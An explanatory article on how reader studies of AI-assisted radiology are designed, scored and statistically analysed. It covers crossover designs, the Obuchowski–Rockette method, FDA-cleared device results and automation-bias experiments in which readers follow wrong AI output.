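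Readers will know whether the circles are on the screen, but they should not know the reference standard, the original report or how many of the 300 patients have a nodule. The people who score the answers should not know which readings were assisted.

For each X-ray, the reader first decides whether to recommend a CT scan, then rates the suspicion of a nodule from 0 to 100. The ratings produce the ROC curve. The FDA recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from the reader's decisions, instead of applying a cut-off to the ratings afterwards.

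The team can score these answers by patient or by location. Suppose a patient has a nodule in the left lung, but the reader misses it and mistakes two crossing vessels in the right lung for one. The answer is correct when scored by patient, because the patient does have a nodule, but counts as both a missed nodule and a false alarm when scored by location. If readers call 84 of the 100 patients with nodules positive but point to the wrong place in 6 of those 84, sensitivity is 84% by patient and 78% by location.

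Scoring by location suits a device meant to show radiologists where to look. Scoring by patient shows more directly who would get a CT scan. In this example, the scan would probably reveal the real nodule anyway. The nodule team uses scoring by location for its main result and reports the results of both methods.

The study also needs a rule for how close a reader's mark must be to the panel's outline to count as a hit. If any overlap counted, software that drew very large circles could help readers score hits without giving them much information. A stricter rule requires the centre of the reader's mark to fall inside the outline. Because an image can have several marks, the team can also plot sensitivity against the number of false marks per image, which gives a free-response ROC (FROC) curve.

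### When the reader sees the AI output

These studies usually compare reading with the device to reading without it. For a second-reading device, the FDA also allows a comparison with two clinicians who both read each image. Researchers can arrange the readings in three main ways.

| Reading order | What the readers do | Workflow it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Record an answer alone, then see the AI output and record a second answer | Second reading |
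| Crossover | Read half the images with AI and half without, then swap the two halves weeks later | Concurrent reading, or AI output first |
| Separate groups | One group reads with AI and another reads without it | Any of these |

In a sequential study, each reader interprets a case without the device and then, within minutes, again with it. Little else changes between the two readings, so small effects are easier to detect. But the second reading also gives readers more time, and some would have found another nodule in that extra minute without the device. Readers may also search less carefully the first time because they know help is coming. Both effects exaggerate the device's benefit. To reduce the second effect, the FDA suggests randomly selecting some cases to be read only without the device, and telling readers which ones only after they have recorded their first answer.

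*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* used a sequential design to compare two versions of chest X-ray software.

In that study, six radiologists read every image unassisted and then with one version, and a month later they did the same with the other version, so each radiologist read every image four times. The investigators randomised which version came first and compared assisted with unassisted readings only within a session. They did not randomise the order of the cases or correct for repeated exposure to them.

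A sequential study would not suit the nodule manufacturer, because its customers will see the circles from the start. Readers in a sequential study commit to an answer before they see the output, so the study could miss much of the automation bias that would occur in use.

The team chooses a crossover instead. In the first session, each reader sees circles on 150 of the images and reads the other 150 without them. After a washout period, which gives readers time to forget the images, each reader sees the first 150 without circles and the other 150 with them. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks, and the team allows six.

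Memory can bias a crossover study in either direction. Suppose readers find 80% of nodules alone, the device truly adds 4 percentage points, and seeing an image a second time adds 2 points. Readers who used the device in the first session also remember some of the circles it drew, which adds another 2 points when they later read without it.

| Order of sessions | Unassisted sensitivity | Assisted sensitivity | Measured gain |
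|---|---|---|---|
| No memory at all | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Unassisted always first | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| Assisted always first | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| Half in each order | 82% | 85% | 3 points |

Balancing the order of readings with and without AI cancels the benefit of seeing a case a second time. But some readers will still remember the AI output when they later read the same case without it, which makes the device seem less useful than it is. A longer washout between readings reduces both effects.

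Not every study balances the order in which readers work with and without AI. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, six radiologists made diagnoses from the written findings of 500 brain scans, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The gap should weaken their memory of individual cases, but anything they learned about the task in the first session would make the AI look more helpful than it was.

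When one group reads with the device and another reads without it, no reader sees an image twice, so remembering a case can't help anyone, but one group may be more skilled. With six readers in each group, swapping a reader who finds 90% of nodules with one from the other group who finds 72% changes the difference between the groups' averages by 6 points, which is more than the device's true effect. Random assignment prevents the team from favouring one group, but only larger groups make a chance imbalance of this size unlikely.

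Separate groups of readers are practical in live care, where a patient can't wait weeks for a second reading. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a study of AI draft reports that randomly assigned 20 radiologists to groups. According to the preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), two junior radiologists independently read each patient's images, one with the AI draft and one without.

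A team can also use the same readers in both arms without showing any reader the same images twice. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) divided 20 chest CT scans into two matched sets. Each of three readers reported one set with draft reports and the other without, and which set came with drafts varied between readers. This design avoids memory effects, but the two sets have to be equally difficult.

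Only the sequential design records what a reader thought just before seeing the AI output, so only this design can show directly that a reader gave up a correct answer. In the other designs, a reader who makes an error with the device might have made it anyway, and radiologists sometimes change their minds between sessions even without AI, so researchers have to estimate the device's influence from the difference between the arms.

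### How the study differs from a working day

One in three patients in the nodule study has a nodule, compared with one in 100 in the imagined hospitals. Readers who notice how common nodules are in the study may search harder and report more faint shadows. This raises their unassisted sensitivity, which leaves fewer misses for the device to correct, and may lower their specificity.

Enrichment also changes how much readers trust the device. Suppose the software circles 90% of nodules and puts a false circle on 10% of healthy images. In a study with 100 nodule images and 200 healthy ones, it would correctly mark 90 images and wrongly mark 20, so about 82% of marked images would contain a nodule. Among 10,000 ordinary patients, 100 of them with nodules, it would correctly mark 90 images and wrongly mark 990, so about 8% of marked images would contain a nodule. A radiologist who has dismissed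 hundreds of false circles may also dismiss a real nodule that a reader in the study would have accepted, and the study would then overstate the device's benefit. The team can limit these effects by adding healthy images and not telling readers the proportion, but only a field test has the true prevalence.

Many reader studies show only the current image, without the referral note or older images. This tends to favour the device, because radiologists would normally use that information to find nodules themselves. It can also make the device look worse, because an older X-ray might show that a spot the device circled hasn't changed in five years, and without it the reader may recommend an unnecessary scan. Providing the same notes and older images in both arms reduces both problems.

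The readers also know that someone is scoring them and that their answers won't affect any patient. They have no queue of other scans and no telephone calls to answer. If they are more careful than usual, they will miss fewer nodules when reading without the device, so the study will understate the device's benefit. But they will also check the device's circles more thoroughly, which hides automation bias. If they are less careful, both effects reverse. The team can use an ordinary workstation, set a realistic pace and record the reading time in both arms. It can't fully remove the effect of being in a study, so the direction of this bias remains uncertain.

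### When the device drafts a report

Suppose the manufacturer's next product drafts a report on the whole chest X-ray for the radiologist to edit and sign. A sequential study makes little sense here, because the radiologist would already have written a report before seeing the draft. The team needs a crossover study or separate groups of readers.

The study's designers must also decide what radiologists start with in the unassisted arm. Acosta and colleagues gave their readers a template describing a normal scan, which is standard practice in radiology. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote their unassisted reports as free text, with no templates or automatic completion. If a hospital already uses templates, a comparison with free text will exaggerate the time that AI drafts would save there.

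Scoring is harder when an AI device drafts reports, because a report can contain many findings and two good reports may describe them differently. The study team can still score important findings one at a time. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a test in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI drafts.

AuntMinnie reports that the drafts also raised sensitivity for certain findings. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, and reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The study's corresponding author worked for the software's developer.

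Other teams ask experts to judge the whole report. They should score the signed report, since that is what reaches the patient's doctor, and should not know whether the radiologist had an AI draft. In *Astra* (2026), six radiologists wrote reports on CT scans in a crossover with a two-week washout, and senior radiologists then scored the reports blind. One scored all the chest reports and another all the abdominal ones, so the study could not measure how much the scores depended on the individual expert.

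Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, had radiologists review 800 reports from live care, half of them written with AI drafts. The reviewers used a four-point scale that separated critical findings, which would change a patient's immediate treatment, from less important ones. They agreed unanimously on only 61% of the reports they rated together.

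The experts also need to score unassisted reports, because radiologists often disagree with each other's work. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, another systematic review, describes a chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The AI result would look much worse without the radiologists' result for comparison. Each percentage came from 8,580 ratings, but these included repeated ratings of the same cases, so they provide less information than ratings of 8,580 separate patients would.

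Some common outcomes are poor measures of accuracy. In *From Bench to Bedside*, at least three experts preferred the assisted report in 52.7% of comparisons, but an expert may prefer a report for its clarity as well as its accuracy. For *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), a radiologist corrected AI reports, and six others then tried to tell them from human reports. This tests how realistic the corrected reports are, not whether a radiologist under normal working conditions would have made the same corrections.

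Readers' own impressions are also weak evidence of safety, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that AI assistance cut their average time per CT scan from about 26 minutes to 13, and they gave favourable ratings overall. The paper treats these as preliminary perceptions and calls for separate tests of accuracy and safety. The share of AI-drafted reports that radiologists sign without changes is ambiguous too. It rose during a study of five radiologists covered in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, and the investigators suggested that this reflected growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were good, or begun to check them less carefully.

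To test how well radiologists check draft reports, a study has to include drafts with errors. Acosta and colleagues used GPT-4 to create drafts from the original radiologists' reports and put one to three errors into half of them. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435 with the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With three readers and 59 reports, the study was too small to rule out an increase in errors. Four of the seven investigators worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which the senior author had co-founded.

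The display in that study also shows why a team should count omissions and false findings separately. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. An invented nodule would therefore stand out, but if the draft missed a real nodule, the radiologist would see only the usual unhighlighted sentence about normal lungs. An overall error count could hide an increase in missed nodules if the drafts also reduced other errors.

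The FDA has not settled what evidence it will expect for these products. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and sets no requirements. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consulting firm Innolitics, describes a proposal to test devices on benchmarks first and then confirm the results with clinical evidence. That evidence could range from tests on stored patient data to prospective studies, and one option includes review by clinicians. Where there is no single correct answer, the device could be compared with the consensus of a clinician panel or the performance of a median clinician. Such a comparison could show that the chest X-ray product's drafts are as good as a typical radiologist's reports. The manufacturer would still need to compare signed reports written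 with and without the drafts to find out whether radiologists correct the remaining errors.

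## How reader-study results are analysed, and what cleared devices showed

The 12 radiologists in the nodule study each read 300 X-rays with the circles and the same 300 without, which gives the team 7,200 readings. The team calculates each radiologist's AUC with and without the circles, then averages the 12 differences. Suppose the average gain is 0.04. Other radiologists will use the device on other patients, so the team also has to work out how different the gain might have been with different radiologists and patients.

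### Why readers and cases are both samples

The device helps some radiologists more than others, so a different group of 12 would have had a somewhat larger or smaller average gain. The gain also depends on the images. If a set of 300 happens to contain many nodules that the software detects and people overlook, all 12 readers will gain more than they would on another set. An analysis can account for both sources of chance variation by treating readers and cases as random samples from larger populations.

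An analysis that treats the readers as fixed ignores the differences between radiologists, so its result applies only to the 12 people in the study. If it treats the cases as fixed, it ignores the differences between sets of patients, and the result applies only to those 300 X-rays. Either shortcut understates the margin of error for the claim a manufacturer wants to make, that the device helps radiologists in general with patients in general.

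Counting every reading as independent is even worse. If all 12 radiologists miss the same nodule behind the heart, the misses are mostly due to that one X-ray. An analysis that treats them as 12 independent misses will make the result look far more certain than it should.

### Calculating the margin of error

Most analysts use the Obuchowski–Rockette method, named after the two statisticians who proposed it, or a special case of it called the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out the current version. It starts with one AUC per reader and condition and treats each as a sum of five parts:

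AUC = overall average + effect of the device + this reader's skill + this reader's personal response to the device + error

The error comes from the choice of cases and from the reader's own inconsistency, since radiologists don't always rate the same image the same way twice. Everyone reads the same cases, so different readers' errors tend to go up and down together. The method estimates how strongly they do so. For J readers who each read every case both ways:

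Variance of the average AUC difference = (2/J) × [MS(T×R) + J × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | Number of readers |
| MS(T×R) | The test-by-reader mean square, which here equals half the variance of the readers' individual gains |
| Cov2 | How far two readers' AUC errors go together when both read in the same condition |
| Cov3 | How far they go together when one reader has the device and the other doesn't |

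Cov2 − Cov3 measures how much chance in the choice of cases raises or lowers every reader's gain from the device at once. If a set of X-rays is easy, readers score well with and without the device, so Cov2 and Cov3 are both high and the difference between them is small. If the set happens to suit the software, readers do well together only when they use it, so Cov2 is larger than Cov3.

Analysts can estimate the covariances by leaving out one case at a time, recalculating all the AUCs and measuring how they change together. If the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 is negative, they replace it with zero. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, part of an online textbook, credits this correction to Hillis.

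In an invented example, a study has 16 radiologists, an MS(T×R) of 0.0008 and a Cov2 − Cov3 of 0.00006. The variance is (2/16) × [0.0008 + 16 × 0.00006], or 0.00022, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.015. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gains that fit the data reasonably well, extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gain. For a measured gain of 0.04, it runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.07, so the device may help very little or a great deal.

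Multiplying out the formula splits the squared standard error into a reader term, 2 × MS(T×R)/J, which is 0.0001, and a case term, 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3), which is 0.00012. Recruiting more readers shrinks only the reader term, so the standard error would fall only to about 0.013 with 32 radiologists and about 0.011 with a thousand.

Doubling the cases instead requires the same number of readings and lowers the standard error more here. It roughly halves the covariances and the part of MS(T×R) that comes from error. If error accounts for 0.0006 of the 0.0008, then having 16 radiologists read twice as many cases would lower the standard error to about 0.011.

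With the same values, the three ways of treating the sample give these results for a gain of 0.04:

| What the analyst treats as random | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | 0.015 | 0.010 to 0.070 |
| Cases only | 0.014 | 0.013 to 0.067 |
| Readers only | 0.010 | 0.019 to 0.061 |

Ignoring variation among cases is the bigger mistake in this example because the radiologists respond to the device in fairly similar ways. If their true gains differed widely, ignoring variation among readers could be worse.

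### How many readers and cases a study needs

A typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 diseased cases and a similar number of healthy ones, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the gain the team hopes to detect. Teams usually aim for a power, or chance of a statistically significant result, of at least 80% if the true gain is as large as they assume.

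Hillis and Schartz illustrate the planning with data from an older study without AI. Five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, on two kinds of MRI from 114 patients. The average AUCs differed by 0.044, with an interval from just below zero to 0.088. A doctor who considers a difference of 0.08 important can't tell from this result whether one kind of MRI is better by that much or the two are about equally good, as often happens when a study is too small.

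To detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% power, a new study would need 213 cases with five readers, 170 with six or 134 with eight. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough, because three people are too few to show how much radiologists differ. A five-reader study would need only 126 cases if the readers were treated as fixed, or 166 if the cases were, but its conclusions would then apply only to those particular readers or cases. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for any study meant to apply to radiologists in general. They complain that researchers often fail to state which populations their conclusions cover.

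The same data show that a study needs more radiologists and more readings if separate groups read with and without the device. Eight radiologists who each read 134 cases both ways produce 2,144 readings. A study with separate groups would need 20 radiologists and 2,700 readings to reach the same power, because differences in skill between the groups no longer cancel out.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

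A manufacturer who wants to show that readers improve with its device runs a superiority test. The study succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above zero, as it does in the example with 16 radiologists.

Some devices are meant to offer a different benefit, such as faster reading, so their manufacturers need only show that accuracy doesn't fall much. The manufacturer chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it considers acceptable, and the study succeeds if the interval excludes a loss that large. Innolitics' *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software* describes such a study in breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. Twenty radiologists read 240 cases, and the margin was an AUC loss of 0.05. The AUC rose by 0.009, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.030, so the device passed for accuracy. This result would have failed a superiority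 test, but the study was designed to show superiority in reading time.

The margin deserves as much scrutiny as the result. A margin of 0.05 allows a loss about as large as the gains that some other manufacturers have presented as a reason to clear their devices, so a device that made radiologists worse could pass the test. The generous margin made no difference in the PowerLook study, where the interval rules out any loss much greater than 0.01. The protocol should still state the margin along with the hypothesis.

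A failed superiority test doesn't establish non-inferiority. If a small study finds no change in AUC, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08, it hasn't shown that the device helps or that it is harmless. Proving non-inferiority doesn't necessarily take fewer cases than proving superiority. With five readers and the MRI data, a manufacturer whose device truly raises the AUC by 0.02 would need 213 cases to prove non-inferiority with a margin of 0.03. Detecting a gain of 0.05 would take the same number.

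### Gains that hide losses

A device can improve radiologists' average accuracy while making some of them less accurate. The Obuchowski–Rockette method estimates how much the true gain varies between readers, separately from chance variation due to the cases sampled. In one example from Hillis and Schartz, the true differences for the middle 95% of readers lie between −0.02 and 0.08. If these were gains from a device, the average gain would be 0.03 and, assuming a normal distribution, about 12% of radiologists would be less accurate with the device than without it. Adding readers to the study would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce the share of radiologists whom the device makes less accurate.

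The same can happen to groups of patients. In a hypothetical study of 100 breast cancers, 20 are in dense tissue, which makes tumours harder to see. With the device, a typical radiologist finds 73 of the other 80 cancers instead of 68, but only 12 of the 20 in dense tissue instead of 14. Overall sensitivity rises from 82% to 85%. The loss of two cancers in dense tissue could easily be chance, so the study cannot establish whether the device makes radiologists worse there. Testing many small groups can also produce false findings, because at the usual 5% significance level about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even when the device makes no difference.

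In standalone testing, OsteoDetect, a device that marks broken wrists, had a specificity of 90.2% across all images, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces. But among unfractured wrists that surgeons had operated on, it wrongly reported a fracture on 22% of frontal X-rays and 25% of side views, compared with 7% and 5% for other unfractured wrists. The summary still describes specificity as high in every group. A third of the test images were taken after surgery, so an orthopaedic clinic with a larger share might see many more false alarms than the overall figure suggests.

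### What a change in accuracy means for screening

People who read a study also need to know what the change would mean for patients. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women who attend breast screening, 50 have cancer. Without the device, the radiologists have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. With it, sensitivity rises to 84% and specificity falls to 88%.

| | Without the device | With the device | Change |
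|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 50 | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| False alarms among 9,950 healthy women | 995 | 1,194 | +199 |
| Share of recalled women who have cancer | 3.9% | 3.4% | −0.5 points |

The programme would recall about 100 more healthy women for each extra cancer it found. In an enriched study with 100 cancers and 100 healthy women, the same change would look favourable, with four more cancers found and two more false alarms.

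Most of this change doesn't require better reading. Under a common statistical model, in which the ratings of diseased and healthy cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC would rise only from about 0.933 to 0.937. Without the software, the radiologists could have found nearly as many extra cancers, with a similar increase in false alarms, by recalling more women.

The AUC can also improve without a clear effect on decisions. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treated readers and cases as random and found a modest gain in AUC and shorter reading times, but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. A hospital therefore needs the sensitivity and specificity of readers' actual decisions, and its own disease prevalence.

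### Results from cleared devices

The public summaries of three devices report gains for assisted readers over unassisted ones. The FDA authorised OsteoDetect, made by Imagen Technologies, as a new device type in 2018. Overjet PARL Assist, which dentists use rather than radiologists, marks periapical radiolucencies, dark areas around the root of a tooth that often indicate infection. MammoScreen 3 is an aid for breast tomosynthesis.

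| | OsteoDetect (2018) | Overjet PARL Assist (2023) | MammoScreen 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 24 clinicians of six kinds | 19 dentists | 23 radiologists |
| Cases | 200, of which 89 had a fracture | 379 X-rays, 190 with a lesion | 240 mammograms |
| AUC (95% interval) | +0.049 (0.019 to 0.080) | +0.048 (0.030 to 0.066) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.101) |
| Sensitivity | +5.6 points | +13.6 points | +8.6 points |
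| Specificity | +2.5 points | −7.1 points | +2.1 points |

The wrist and dental devices improved AUC by almost the same amount, but clinicians reading wrist images raised fewer false alarms when using their device, while dentists raised more with theirs. These figures don't show which device is best, because the cases and readers differed. They probably also overstate the benefit of AI devices as a whole, because a product whose study failed is less likely to reach the market and have a public summary.

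#### OsteoDetect

Only four of the 24 readers were radiologists. The others were orthopaedic surgeons, emergency doctors, emergency physician assistants, internists and family doctors, four of each. According to the decision summary on Innolitics, each reader interpreted all 200 cases with and without the software, at least a month apart. A panel of three hand surgeons decided by majority which wrists had a fracture. With the software, the AUC rose from 0.840 to 0.889, sensitivity from 74.7% to 80.3% and specificity from 88.9% to 91.4%.

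Imagen analysed the AUC with the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, which suits this kind of data, but its intervals for sensitivity are too narrow. The summary gives assisted sensitivity as 80.3%, with an interval from 78.5% to 81.9%, which was calculated by counting 24 readings of each of the 89 fractured wrists as 2,136 independent readings. If the readers had always agreed with one another, there would have been only 89 independent results, and the interval would have run from about 71% to 87%. Readers do disagree, so the correct width is between the two.

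The summary then cites the lack of overlap between the assisted and unassisted intervals as proof of improvement. That reasoning fails because the intervals are too narrow. The improvement may still be real, because the same people read the same wrists with and without AI, which removes much of the random variation from the comparison. The right analysis would have calculated an interval for the difference itself.

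Imagen later obtained clearance for a second fracture aid, FractureDetect. Readers in its study started from a higher level, but their AUC still rose from 0.912 to 0.952 and their sensitivity from 81.9% to 90.0%, according to Innolitics.

#### Overjet PARL Assist

This study was a crossover with a four-week washout. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the dentists' specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1% when they used the software. The software alone had a specificity of 82.2%, although on a larger set of images. Dentists using the software therefore seem to have raised false alarms at a higher rate than either the dentists or the software did alone. That could happen if they kept most of their own false alarms and accepted some of the software's.

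The balance between extra correct detections and extra false alarms depends on how common lesions are. Half the X-rays in the study had one. If one in ten did, the dentists would correctly identify about 14 more X-rays with a lesion per 1,000 and wrongly flag about 64 more without one. Dentists can test a suspicious tooth in other ways before they treat it, so the extra false alarms may be acceptable. But the study's main result, an AUC gain of 0.048, does not show this trade-off.

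#### MammoScreen 3 and Lunit INSIGHT DBT

Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)* reports the clearest gain of the three. The readers were certified radiologists who could compare each mammogram with an earlier one, as they usually can in practice. If the gains were the same for the 10,000 women in the screening example, radiologists using the device would find about four more cancers and raise about 209 fewer false alarms.

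Lunit's aid for breast tomosynthesis succeeded more narrowly. In its original reader study, radiologists read 258 exams, 65 of them with cancer. Innolitics reports an AUC of 0.897 without the software and 0.915 with it. The p-value was 0.0498, just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the confidence interval for the gain must begin almost exactly at zero. The separate intervals for the two AUCs overlap heavily (0.858 to 0.936 and 0.874 to 0.955), but this doesn't contradict the significant result, because the same readers read the same exams with and without the software.

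On 26 March 2026 the FDA cleared version 1.2 of the Lunit device. Lunit relied on standalone tests to establish equivalence with version 1.1 (FDA, 2026). The software analysed 3,277 exams and reached an AUC of 0.939, with an interval from 0.930 to 0.947. The lower end of the interval met the goal of exceeding 0.903.

The new version works with two more makes of scanner, which a standalone test can examine well. It also lets the user choose among three thresholds for marking an exam, and this changes what the radiologist sees. Applied to the same 10,000 women, the test results for the software alone give these numbers:

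| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers marked, of 50 | Healthy women marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 91.1% | 77.6% | about 46 | about 2,227 |
| 0.3 | 88.4% | 83.7% | about 44 | about 1,624 |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 93.4% | about 41 | about 653 |

At the highest threshold, the software marks about five fewer cancers and nearly 1,600 fewer healthy women than at the default. A standalone test can't show whether radiologists would trust the rarer marks more or search less carefully when an exam has none.

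The company also compared the software alone with 15 radiologists reading 258 exams unaided. Innolitics lists an AUC of 0.943 for the software and 0.898 for the average radiologist. The original reader study also had 258 exams, and radiologists aided by the earlier version had an AUC of 0.915. If the exams were the same, the new version alone did better than those aided radiologists. Some of that gap may come from improvements to the software, and some from readers who dismissed correct marks.

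Like Lunit, the maker of another tomosynthesis aid (K253825) supported an update with standalone tests. Innolitics describes two non-inferiority studies, of 2,425 and 684 exams. One checked performance on images from an additional make of scanner, and the other checked it with and without patients' earlier exams. Relying on standalone tests is reasonable when an update leaves the user's task unchanged. After several updates, though, the only reader study may be of a version that no hospital still uses.

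### What the public summaries leave out

The FDA sees much more evidence than it publishes, so counting the tests reported in its public summaries can mislead. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the public documents of 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024. They found human-in-the-loop testing for 56 devices (8%), clinical testing for 208 (29%) and prospective testing for 33 (5%). From this they concluded that manufacturers had tested only 56 of the devices with any human operator.

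The 8% is a poor estimate of how often the makers of detection and diagnosis aids test them with readers. The researchers acknowledge that a manufacturer may have run a test that its summary omits, and many of the devices fall outside the rules on reader performance.

*Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a preprint by developers of several cleared devices, distinguishes rigour, which is how good the testing was, from transparency, which is how much of it outsiders can see. Such counts tend to merge the two, but a summary with little detail is direct evidence only of poor transparency.

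Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute developed the distinction in a paper for the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Carey describes the paper in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*. Diab and Lotter suspect that nearly all makers of AI measurement software have tested it on real patient data, even when the summary mentions none. In their experience, the FDA also expects test data from several hospitals whose data was not used to train the software. They add that summaries become less informative as a company modifies a device and files further 510(k)s.

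Their account relies partly on unwritten rules they learned as developers, which outsiders can't check. It is consistent with the holds the FDA placed on every submission for one type of device. But even if the hidden testing is good, a hospital can't use it to decide whether a device suits its own patients.

Allegretto, in *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, reports on an older review of the summaries for 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021. Only 4% of the summaries gave patient demographics, 5.3% gave the specifications of the imaging machines, and about half stated the reference standard. The newer summaries described above do better on all three, at least in part. Lunit's, for example, gives the patients' average age and race and the number of exams from each make of scanner.

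Diab and Lotter want the FDA to require a reporting checklist for every 510(k) summary and to support a third-party database of test results. They also recommend reader studies for all AI that removes noise from images or reconstructs them, and prospective studies for software that interprets images without a clinician. They would still accept tests on stored images for software that assists a clinician.

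A checklist could usefully include each reader's anonymised result. The OsteoDetect summary reports improvement in all six professional groups but gives no AUC for any of them, and the Overjet summary doesn't show whether any dentist did worse with the device. Hillis and Schartz would also like researchers to publish the variances and covariances, which are rarely published now. Other teams could then plan studies of the right size, and outsiders could estimate how many readers are likely to do worse with a device.

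Neither summary separates the cases in which the software was right from those in which it was wrong. In the OsteoDetect study, readers missed a fracture in 540 readings without the software and in 421 with it, 119 fewer. The published totals would be the same whether readers corrected 119 misses and made no new ones, or corrected 219 and missed 100 fractures they had found unaided. Imagen warns in its labelling that users may rely too heavily on the absence of a mark, which could cause such new misses.

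## Experiments on how readers respond to wrong AI output

An ordinary reader study gives little information about a device's errors, because an accurate device makes few of them and the average hides their effect. Suppose the nodule software marks 90 of the 100 nodules in the study and misses the other 10. The average reader might get these invented results:

| | Found without the software | Found with the software |
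|---|---|---|
| 90 nodules that the software marks | 74 | 81 |
| 10 nodules that it misses | 6 | 4 |
| All 100 nodules | 80 | 85 |

Readers' sensitivity rises by 5 points with the software, and the study succeeds. But readers using the software found a third fewer of the nodules it missed than they had found alone. Only 10 images contribute to that estimate, so the team could not measure the loss precisely even if it tried.

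*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers' average AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.900 with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in about three-quarters of those where it reported one that wasn't there. These readers were not very accurate alone and would have made some of the same errors without AI, so the percentages are an upper limit on how often the AI misled them.

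To study automation bias, researchers need more wrong output than a good device normally produces. Some invent or alter the AI output, which lets them choose the errors. Others collect images on which a real product failed, so the errors resemble those radiologists will see at work.

### Missing what the software did not mark

In 2004 Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues compared two groups of readers, one that saw prompts from an older kind of detection software for mammograms and one that read without them. Among cancers that the software had failed to mark, readers without the software recognised 46% and readers with it recognised 21%, according to *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Part of this gap could come from differences in skill between the two groups.

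Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same radiologists read every image with and without AI. Six radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, called for a follow-up CT scan. They went through the set four times, at least a month apart, first unaided and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. The programs did not exist. One of the investigators had written all the "normal" and "abnormal" labels and had made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The team left out one radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story. The other five made these errors on the 12 cases:

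| Condition | Missed cancers that the AI called normal | Unneeded CT scans for healthy patients that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label only, AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label only, AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and a box around the suspicious area, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers unaided, but a false "normal" label made them miss between a fifth and a third. These estimates are imprecise because five readers and four cancers give only 20 readings per condition, and the 95% interval for the 33.0% miss rate runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. Correct labels made the radiologists more accurate than they were alone, so the experiment doesn't show that such a program would do harm overall.

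The best recent evidence comes from errors made by a real product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited 10 readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, the UK's public screening service. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's software.

The team chose the set to include 14 cancers that the software failed to mark and 14 healthy women whose images it did mark. On the unmarked cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers to between five and six. Everyone read the images without AI first, so familiarity should have raised the second score, which makes the fall more convincing.

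On the unmarked cancers, eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 gaze pauses a second when readers used the software and 0.47 when they did not. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the investigators, who take this as a sign of reduced search effort. But the rate of pauses fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The limits Hall lists include the use of a single vendor's software and readers' lack of experience with it.

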